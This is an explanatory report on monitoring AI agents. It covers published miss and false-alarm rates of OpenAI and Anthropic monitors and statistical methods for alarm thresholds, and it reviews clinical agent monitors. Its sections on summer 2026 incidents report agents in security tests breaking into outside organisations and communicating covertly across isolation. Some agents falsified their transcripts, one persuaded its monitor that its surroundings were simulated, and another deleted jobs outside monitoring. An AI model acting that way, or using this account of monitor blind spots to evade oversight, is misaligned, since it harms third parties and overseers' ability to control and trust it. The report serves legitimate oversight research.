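Tarre also reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others that they had not. Its recall could still be well below 100%, because both the employees and the monitor may have missed some incidents. Suppose there were 100 incidents and employees reported only the 20 conspicuous ones. A monitor that caught those 20 and ten others would have a recall of 30%. Employees and the monitor probably do tend to catch the same incidents, because an incident that is obvious to a person is often obvious to a language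 model.

Ten reports are also too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if employees' reports were a random sample of all incidents, catching all ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as low as 74%.

OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore some evidence that obvious scheming is rare among these agents, but much weaker evidence that well-hidden scheming is rare.

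### Monitors that act before the agent does

Both companies also sell coding agents with monitors that check actions before they run, and both have published error rates for these monitors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a monitor that approves actions in place of the user. Users had been accepting 93% of the requests. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For the rest, a language model makes a quick decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, with reasoning, before making the final decision.

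The second look makes the monitor usable by reducing false alarms. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, which the company counts as false alarms, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% for "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so, like the incidents OpenAI's employees reported, they are cases that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not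 authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

A false alarm is less disruptive here than in ProbGuard's halting mode, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try a safer route. The system hands control back to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

OpenAI's equivalent is a second agent that reviews any request by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where Codex can act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

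In OpenAI's own traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests, all of which users had approved. The false-alarm rate may be lower than the remaining 0.9%, because users who approve nearly everything will approve some harmful actions, and the reviewer may have been right to refuse those. The reviewer also never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

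#### How the miss rate depends on the test

| Monitor | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August | artificial attacks by outside testers | 7% |
| OpenAI, April | artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
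| Anthropic, outside test | deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of an experiment that tested the monitor on 253 actions. The tasks put things the agent was allowed to touch next to things it wasn't. The monitor missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Some of the misses were actions that Anthropic's system lets through without review, but the monitor also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it was supposed to check. Another language model labelled the actions and humans verified the labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a miss rate measured on clear-cut cases is evidently a poor guide to the miss rate on ambiguous ones, which are most of what a drifting agent produces.

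Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in place of one approval request. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the monitor blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Both missed the danger in 110 cases. Testers also became less careful as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

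This is good evidence that a person who clicks "approve" all day is a weak safeguard. It is harder to say how weak, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database or a clinician with a patient. They also judged only one kind of request. Anthropic found that real users accepted 97% of requests to run an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may pay more attention when a system asks them less often and about something larger.

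The same publication compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the monitor. Users chose which mode to work in, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

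Testers from the British firm Apollo Research also attacked the monitor. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate on their attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

### Who noticed the incidents of summer 2026

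In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The incidents show how long serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed at companies that know a great deal about monitoring. The agents were working without some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often break-ins happen in ordinary use.

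#### The OpenAI agents

The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages on an improvised board. The first messages date from the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. The attack began on 11 July and eventually involved about 700 agents. A live monitor would therefore have had more than two days to detect the unauthorised communication before the attack started.

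It is less clear whether any monitor raised an alarm. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation and does not know why so many of the agents stopped early on 12 July. The monitor OpenAI had described in March was for coding agents in everyday internal use, so the absence of top-level alerts from it is little evidence about agents in a security test.

The investigation also revealed a weakness of reviewing logs afterwards. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

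#### The Anthropic agents

Anthropic's incidents took longer to discover. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three to April. Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests noticed at the time. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it was able to reach had not detected the intrusions.

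The fastest response came from an outside party, a public software registry, whose security system removed a malicious package about an hour after one of the agents uploaded it. By then, 15 computers had installed it. The system needed no information about the agent because it checked the package.

The search in July missed a fourth case, from January, because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic reported in September that it had found the case in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity.

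The main reason is that there was little monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of a company report, gives the sampling rates. They ranged from 100% of the output of common agent systems to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, and the incidents took place in a category sampled at 0.2%. If the sampling is random, a single harmful call in that category has a one in 500 chance of being reviewed, so even an excellent monitor would miss almost all such calls.

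People at Anthropic manually reviewed about 50 runs a week. ai.rud.is also describes an internal agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working outside the monitoring system. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

#### Would the monitors have caught them?

Anthropic later ran its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The monitors included auto mode, which runs before each action, and one that runs after the fact and also reads the agent's reasoning.

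| Agent | Actions auto mode would have blocked | After-the-fact monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | would probably have missed it; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | would have caught it, but only after the agent wrote that it had done harm |

The Mythos 5 case concerned Anthropic most and was the one the after-the-fact monitor would have missed. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

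This is an argument for hiding an agent's reasoning from its monitor, as auto mode does. The case of the internal research model is an argument against hiding it, because the monitor there depended on the agent's own admission. OpenAI's monitor also reads the reasoning, so it may be open to the same kind of persuasion. A sensible design might run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

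Anthropic has since built a monitor for its tests that blocks escape attempts before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It reports that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, which is encouraging but unsurprising, since the company built it in response to them. Anthropic does not give the monitor's false-alarm rate, which is just as important. Anthropic does not use auto mode in security tests because it flags too much legitimate work there.

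### The gaps that practitioners report

Many of these difficulties were familiar to people who work with AI systems. Rao and colleagues collected their views at three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They combined these views with a review of 87 papers and sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring. The clinic examples in the table are invented.

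| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example for the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do clinicians correct more of its drafts than before? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does it always get an answer from the laboratory system? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for the people who use it? | Can a clinician see which potassium result it used? |
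| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can text planted in a record change an order? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does it open only the records it may open? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it do people good overall? | Are patients healthier for it? |

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly about security and how well agents keep to what users want. They include very little on whether the agents leave anyone better off, which a clinic would presumably want to know first.

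The most basic gap is the lack of settled methods and vocabulary, and participants repeatedly asked for guidance. Organisations also share too little about their data, models and incidents. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Other gaps are more technical, such as how to detect gradual changes in performance, recognise deceptive behaviour, and combine logs from systems spread over many machines. Anthropic had a similar logging problem when it could not link its customers' requests into sessions.

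Rao and colleagues also list questions that practitioners have not settled, including how often to monitor, how much of the work to automate, and how to avoid burdening users. Their report documents opinions and published work but does not test any monitor, so it does not rank the possible answers.

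## How much can an alarm or a risk score be relied on?

Even a monitor that does well in tests can raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 4.2% of the others. On an average day, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and about 420 false ones (0.042 × 9,990), so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

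Reviewing the 430 flagged runs would still uncover 95% of the harmful ones, while 430 randomly chosen runs would include fewer than 0.5 harmful runs on average. But at five minutes per alarm, the review would take about 36 hours of work a day.

The table shows the effect of lower false-alarm rates in the same example. The last column gives the number of harmless runs the monitor would have to check without a false alarm for a tester to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below the rate in the first column.

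| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Harmless test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 420 | 2% | 70 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 30,000 |

Published tests are often much smaller than this. The 4.2% is the highest rate that He and colleagues found for RGE with its two larger models, and it comes from one false alarm in 24 harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 20%, which would mean about 100 to 2,000 false alarms a day.

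Per-step false alarms also add up over long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless 100-step runs at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Keeping that share to 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.05%. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an unfamiliar laboratory code might set off the monitor at every step of one run and at no step of the next. Clustering reduces the number of runs flagged, but the size of the reduction can only be measured by testing the monitor on whole runs.

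Block rates per action and per session can differ widely, as Anthropic's auto mode illustrates. In the company's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, contained at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but if false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would be enough to affect 10% of sessions with about 26 reviewed actions each.

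### A high AUC can come from knowing which tasks are hard

Systems that predict whether an agent will fail often have a reported AUC between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a predictor could score that well without using any data from the run. In its example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because all ten attempts get the same score.

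In one study's benchmarks, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC were runs of different tasks or by different models. For pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, when stopping would save less.

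The study concerns failed tasks, and a harmful action such as an unauthorised data export may be easier to recognise than a coding attempt that is going badly. The same problem could still arise in the clinic, where a monitor could reach a high AUC by scoring every opioid renewal above every lisinopril renewal, without helping anyone decide which lisinopril renewal to stop.

### Calibration

Risk scores are calibrated if they match how often runs go wrong, so that about a fifth of the runs scored 0.2 go wrong. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halves every score in a calibrated set, the AUC stays the same, but about a fifth of the runs now scored 0.1 go wrong. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found that recalibrating agents' estimates of their own success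 could greatly change measures that reward accurate probabilities while leaving ranking measures almost unchanged.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and how often the predicted event occurred, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model, the critic, to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. For agents built on GLM-4.7, the critic had an excellent AUC of 0.966 but an ECE of 0.355, so its scores were off by about 36 percentage points on average.

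They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each prediction by a constant fitted to separate data. For GLM-4.7 the constant was 8.81. A predicted failure probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.60. Dividing by 8.81 gives about 0.52, which is a probability of 63%. The correction lowered the ECE to 0.150 without changing the order of the scores.

A calibrated score can still be useless. In the example with 10,000 runs, a monitor that gave every run a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not separate harmful runs from harmless ones. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose that half the runs in a test set are harmful, and that 90% of the runs scored 0.9 are harmful. If only one run in 1,000 is harmful in use, and harmful and harmless runs otherwise look as they did in the test, a run scored 0.9 has a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

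Some monitors produce scores that are hard to use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a content filter that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

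False alarms can accumulate over a run even when each score is calibrated, because every step is another chance for one. Several statistical methods address this.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of data. It adds up signs of trouble and subtracts a fixed allowance k at each step:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k).

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) applied it to 20 recorded coding runs. In that test, e is 1 if an action returned an error and 0 otherwise, k is 0.1, and the monitor raises an alarm when g reaches 1. One error raises g from 0 to 0.9, and each clean action then lowers it by 0.1. A second error sets off the alarm if no more than eight clean actions separate the two. The allowance, k, keeps small, steady deviations from adding up, as they can in RGE's running total.

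Modgil also tested a score that faded by half every 150 seconds. With one second or less between actions, it reached the alarm threshold in all 20 runs and stayed there. With gaps of 60 seconds, it reached the threshold in one run, and with longer gaps it never did. CUSUM counts steps, so its alarms were the same at every speed. A clinic that used a clock-based score could therefore weaken its monitor by making the agent wait for a clinician's approval.

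A higher CUSUM threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, and no value suits every setting. *KAISEN* (2026), which used CUSUM to watch clinical risk models for growing unfairness, tried three thresholds and found that none caught every change. It recommends no default because the right threshold depends on data from the population where the model is used. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold automatically in a network of agents, to hold false alarms to a chosen share of steps. But its published formula raises the threshold after a step without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm, which is the opposite of what that purpose requires.

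#### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags at any point. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a version that works with any step-by-step safety score:

1. Collect n harmless runs similar to those the monitor will see in use.
2. Record the lowest safety score in each run, since this is the score that would set off an alarm.
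3. Choose the highest threshold at which the number of flagged runs, k, satisfies (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε, where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

With 199 harmless runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of collected runs, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit.

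In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, the method stayed within its limits. On mathematics, it raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution. Its recall was close to 100% when the underlying score came from a model trained for the task, but below 80% when the score came from a general safety filter.

#### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test lets a monitor check its evidence after every step without losing control of the overall false-alarm rate. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

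Mₜ = P(scores so far | failing run) / P(scores so far | successful run).

In a successful run, M behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long they play. An alarm that triggers when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off during a successful run. If every score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, M doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and the alarm triggers at the fifth.

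This guarantee requires the exact probabilities, but developers have to estimate them. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from labelled successful runs. With the researchers' settings, it needs at least 116 such runs for a 5% limit, 765 for a 1% limit, and about 10,000 for a 0.1% limit. These are in addition to the runs used to estimate the probabilities.

Their experiments used mathematics problems and question answering, including medical exam questions. On one set, with a limit of 40%, treating the original scores as probabilities flagged 60% of successful runs and 84% of failing ones. E-valuator flagged 31% and 78%, respectively. Schirmer and colleagues found that their simpler threshold performed about as well as e-valuator and raised its alarms earlier.

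The agent monitors in the earlier sections mostly lack such limits. RGE's designers chose its thresholds themselves, ProbGuard's designers compared several, and Anthropic reports error rates measured after the fact. Dantas and colleagues found that live monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. Conformal thresholds and e-valuator could be added to an existing monitor, since both need only its scores and some labelled runs. But neither would measure how much harm the monitor misses, and their guarantees stop holding if new runs no longer resemble the labelled ones, for example after a change of model.

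### Making the alarms manageable

Closely reviewing every step takes a lot of computation. At RGE's token use and its test runs' average of 7.9 steps, 10,000 runs a day would take roughly 310 to 420 million tokens. Calls to a language model may also be too slow for some uses, a concern Ferrando raises about driving and medical robotics. Signals that take less computation can be much weaker. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced an outside checking model with the probabilities the monitored model had assigned to its own words, recall fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

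One solution is to run a quick check on everything and a closer check only on what the quick one flags, as auto mode does. According to Anthropic's figures, the closer check cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the harmful actions that the quick check had caught. In the example at the start of this section, those proportions would reduce the 420 false alarms a day to about 20 and the 9.5 correct ones to about 8.4. About 30% of alarms would then be real, up from 2%, but one more harmful run a day would be missed.

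The threshold can also depend on the stakes. If blocking a harmless action causes a loss of C and allowing a harmful one causes a loss of L, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds C/(C + L). With C set to 1, the threshold is 20% for a duplicate message with a loss of 4, and 0.1% for a dangerous drug order with a loss of 999. This calculation makes sense only if the scores are calibrated. Auto mode uses a simpler version. File reads pass without review, but the monitor is designed never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks.

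#### Light interventions

A false alarm matters less if the agent only has to reconsider, as in auto mode, but experiments by Vasudev and colleagues show that even a warning can do damage. When their critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or left it in place and added a warning. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64.0% of a set of research questions without interventions, 38.0% with rollbacks and 34.7% with warnings, although the critic's AUC for this agent was 0.897.

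Whether interventions help depends on three rates. The agent fails a share p of tasks when left alone, interventions rescue a share r of those failures, and they spoil a share d of the successes. The success rate rises only if

p × r > (1 − p) × d.

In a household simulation, a 50-task pilot gave p ≈ 89%, r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%. Since p × r (0.107) was greater than (1 − p) × d (0.062), the researchers predicted a small benefit. The full test confirmed this, with a gain of up to 2.8 percentage points.

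The condition is very hard to meet for an agent that rarely fails. The clinic's renewal agent needed three corrections in two thousand drafts, so p is 0.15%. Even interventions that fixed every bad draft would lower the success rate if they spoiled more than about 0.15% of the good ones. A clinic might still want them, since a delayed renewal is usually less serious than a dangerous one, but it would need to know how many delays it was accepting for each error prevented.

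### Do the agent and its monitor make the same mistakes?

Auto mode's monitor is a Claude model that supervises other Claude models. If the renewal agent misreads a potassium result in an unfamiliar unit, a monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistake and approve the order. Anthropic's published miss rates combine these shared errors with other misses.

The company's experiment with 1,053 testers shows that even people and a model can miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the monitor let through. If their errors had been independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Requiring both to approve a command would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. Two similar models could have more misses in common, but the experiment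 did not test that.

The usual remedy is to combine different monitors. Two monitors might each catch 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flag 4.2% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If either can raise an alarm, together they miss only 0.25% of harmful runs but flag 8.2% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they catch 90% of harmful runs and flag 0.18% of harmless ones, which gives about 9 correct and 18 false alarms a day in the earlier example. The benefit depends on how much the monitors' errors differ, not just on the number of monitors. If half of one monitor's false alarms are also false alarms for the other, requiring agreement gives 210 false alarms a day instead of 18.

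Monitors can differ in the information they receive as well as in the model they use. Auto mode's monitor does not receive the agent's own messages or the results of its tool calls, and it performed worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included this information. A separate program scans the tool results for planted instructions, so an attack has to get past both the scanner and the monitor. However, without the withheld information, the monitor can't recognise invented identifiers. The ordinary program that Sah and colleagues propose could detect them, and it would not share a language model's misreadings.

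Some recent models recognise when they are being tested or are harder to monitor through their written reasoning, so a monitor may perform worse in use than its test results suggest.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

- The number of harmless runs in the test and the number flagged, counted per run and on work like the buyer's own. "No false alarms" in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.
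- The expected number of correct and false alarms per day at a stated base rate, and the staff time needed to review them.
- Recall on ambiguous cases and omissions, including cases that the vendor did not find with the same monitor.
- How often the alarm comes before the harmful action, and how much time it leaves.
- For a monitor that predicts failure, its AUC among runs of the same task, next to the result of a predictor that knows only the task.
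- For a risk score, a table of predicted and actual frequencies at the buyer's base rate.
- A pilot that runs the same tasks with and without the monitor. Fifty tasks can reveal serious disruption, but if the monitor spoils none of 50 successes, it may still spoil up to about 6% in the long run.
- The model behind the monitor, the information it receives, and a commitment to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the agent or the monitor.

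## What monitoring has been built or tested for clinical agents?

Clinics have few monitors to choose from for an agent that renews prescriptions. Researchers and companies have built systems that check who may read a patient's data, how stable an agent's diagnosis is, whether a proposed action follows hospital policy, and how imaging software behaves over time. Results from live patient care have been published for only one of these systems, which supervises an agent that writes up consultations. None of the systems has been tested for its effect on patient safety.

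Hospitals have so far used few agents. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, found 43 studies of healthcare agents up to December 2025, 36 of them from that year. Most took place in simulations or laboratories, and they rarely reported clinical outcomes or safety. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate agents, still lists as an open question which monitors can detect drift early enough to contain it.

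### Who may read which data

In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code to search ten databases. They tested it on EICU-AC, a set of 316 cases, each with a question, the data needed to answer it, and the role of the person asking (physician, nurse or general administrator). Clinicians and ChatGPT together decided which data each role may read.

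In one case, a nurse asks a question that requires the medication and diagnosis databases. Nurses may read the medication database but not the diagnosis database, so the monitor should refuse. GuardAgent's language model plans the check and turns the plan into a short program. The program compares the databases the agent used with the list of those nurses may read, finds that "diagnosis" is not on the list, and denies access. When a language model judged the same case without writing a program, it added the diagnosis database to the nurse's list and granted access.

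The table gives the results with GPT-4, as counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Forbidden requests refused (of 162) | Refused with all the forbidden data named | Permitted requests refused (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's own instructions | 147 | 81 | 45 |
| Separate model that judges without a program | 162 | 110 | 8 |
| GuardAgent | 158 | 158 | 0 |

The separate model caught the four forbidden requests that GuardAgent missed, but it raised some false alarms and often gave the wrong reason. Putting the rules in the agent's own instructions cut its accuracy on permitted questions to 3.2%. This is good evidence for keeping the monitor separate from the agent.

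GuardAgent checks a log that includes the agent's final answer, so the check happens after the agent has searched the databases. GuardAgent can still withhold the answer from the nurse, but a check at this point would be too late to stop an order the agent had already sent.

More importantly, the test covers only access to data and provides no evidence about the safety of care. Xiang and colleagues used only questions that EHRAgent had answered correctly. If a physician with full access asked for a potassium result and the agent returned another patient's, GuardAgent would have no rule against it. RGE's intensive-care runs, which used tasks from the same test set, tested whether the agent kept to its task, which also does not show whether a patient would be safe.

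### When to hand a diagnosis to a clinician

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to decide which of an agent's diagnoses a clinician should review. The agent runs on a hospital's own computers, so patient data stay in the hospital. In each simulated consultation, the agent interviews a language model playing the patient, requests examination findings and test results, and then submits a diagnosis. The 551 main cases came from the records of one US hospital and covered seven conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia.

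The method relies on the fact that language models vary from run to run:

1. The agent goes through the whole consultation five times.
2. A small language model turns each of the five diagnoses into an embedding and measures how similar they are, which gives a consistency score.
3. If the score is at least 0.90, the agent handles the case alone. Otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

| | Agent correct | Agent wrong | Total |
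|---|---|---|---|
| Handled alone | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Sent to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| All cases | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The method flagged 49 of 52 incorrect diagnoses (94% recall) and 230 of 499 correct ones (a 46% false-alarm rate). That false-alarm rate would be too high for a monitor that interrupts an agent's work, but it is more acceptable here because the alternative is for a clinician to review every case. Of the cases the method did not flag, 1.1% were misdiagnosed, although with only three errors the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

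Consistency was a better guide than the probability the model assigned to its own words (AUC 0.860 versus 0.747). It was also more reliable when the researchers removed the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up its symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and its consistency also fell sharply. In the pneumonia cases, however, the probability the model assigned to its words rose as its accuracy fell.

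Checking for consistency across runs can't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time. In one case, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient's high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Extra runs reduced errors in the cases the agent handled alone. It made seven errors with three runs, three errors with five runs, and one error with ten runs. But five runs used about five times as many tokens as one.

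The method did worse on 990 harder cases from published case reports, where the AUC was 0.719. At the most accurate threshold tested, the agent would have handled 32.0% of the cases on its own and got 89.9% of those right, leaving about 32 wrong. Some of the answers counted as wrong were reasonable early diagnoses that differed from what later tests showed, but the physicians who reviewed a sample also found potentially harmful errors.

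A hospital also has to set the threshold again for each installation. At a threshold of 0.85, switching to a different embedding model raised the share of cases the agent kept from 62.6% to 73.9%, without making it more accurate on them. The agent was less accurate for older patients, so a hospital would need to check whether a single threshold is safe for all ages.

All of these tests were simulations, which matters particularly for this method because a real patient would probably object to going through the same interview five times. If the five runs shared one interview instead, they would probably agree more often, even when the agent had asked the wrong questions.

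Letting the agent consult a medical language model that criticised its diagnosis did not improve its accuracy, which was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent with a risk model that monitors the whole diagnostic process during the consultation. The model flags dangers to the patient so that a physician can take over at any point. The agent diagnosed 26,018 cases from existing datasets, but its accuracy on them doesn't show how often the risk model would alert a physician at the right time.

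### Checking an action before it happens

The closest match for the renewal agent is *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), which describes a supervisor designed for agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging referrals or nursing-home places. The agent may only propose an action, and a separate program checks the proposal in five stages against fixed rules and a frozen copy of the patient's data. The renewal examples are invented.

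1. *Permission*: may this agent draft orders for this patient?
2. *Evidence*: does the potassium value in the proposal link to an actual laboratory result?
3. *Policy*: is the result recent enough under the clinic's rules?
4. *Completeness*: does the order include a dose and a quantity, and are they consistent?
5. *Responsibility*: which clinician is in charge, and does that person have to sign?

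The program can approve the proposal, return it for revision, veto it or refer it to a person. High-risk orders stay drafts until a clinician signs them.

This design addresses several weaknesses of the monitors in earlier sections. The evidence check should catch invented identifiers, and a request for revision lets the agent finish the task after a refusal. The supervisor also follows each task until it is complete and alerts staff to delays, which could catch omissions. Like the domain-specific trust scores, ClinGuard tracks results for each type of task and can automatically reduce what the agent may do alone.

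Clinical rules often contain terms that a program can't check directly. ClinGuard replaces them with measurements where possible. For example, a hospital might define "haemodynamic instability", a dangerous failure of the circulation, as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the program has to interpret free text, a separate tool extracts the meaning and gives a confidence score. A low-confidence result can lead to revision or referral but never to approval. The suggested starting threshold is 0.9, and each hospital would adjust it for each kind of task while the system ran in the background.

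ClinGuard is still a proof of concept. Wu and colleagues ran it on past hospital records, not in live care, and do not claim that it improves safety or saves work. They propose a pilot at Duke University. The closest earlier work is a set of monitoring agents that stopped all 162 staged attacks, but Wu and colleagues point out that these agents were not tested on harmless cases, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

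*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes, but does not test, monitoring ward robots against clinical pathways, the standard plans of care for particular conditions. It argues against anomaly scores because staff can't tell from a high score which clinical requirement the robot has broken or who should step in. The same objection applies to software agents.

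### Hyperscribe: an agent inside the health record

Hyperscribe is an agent that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's electronic record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use in medical practices. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and funded the study.

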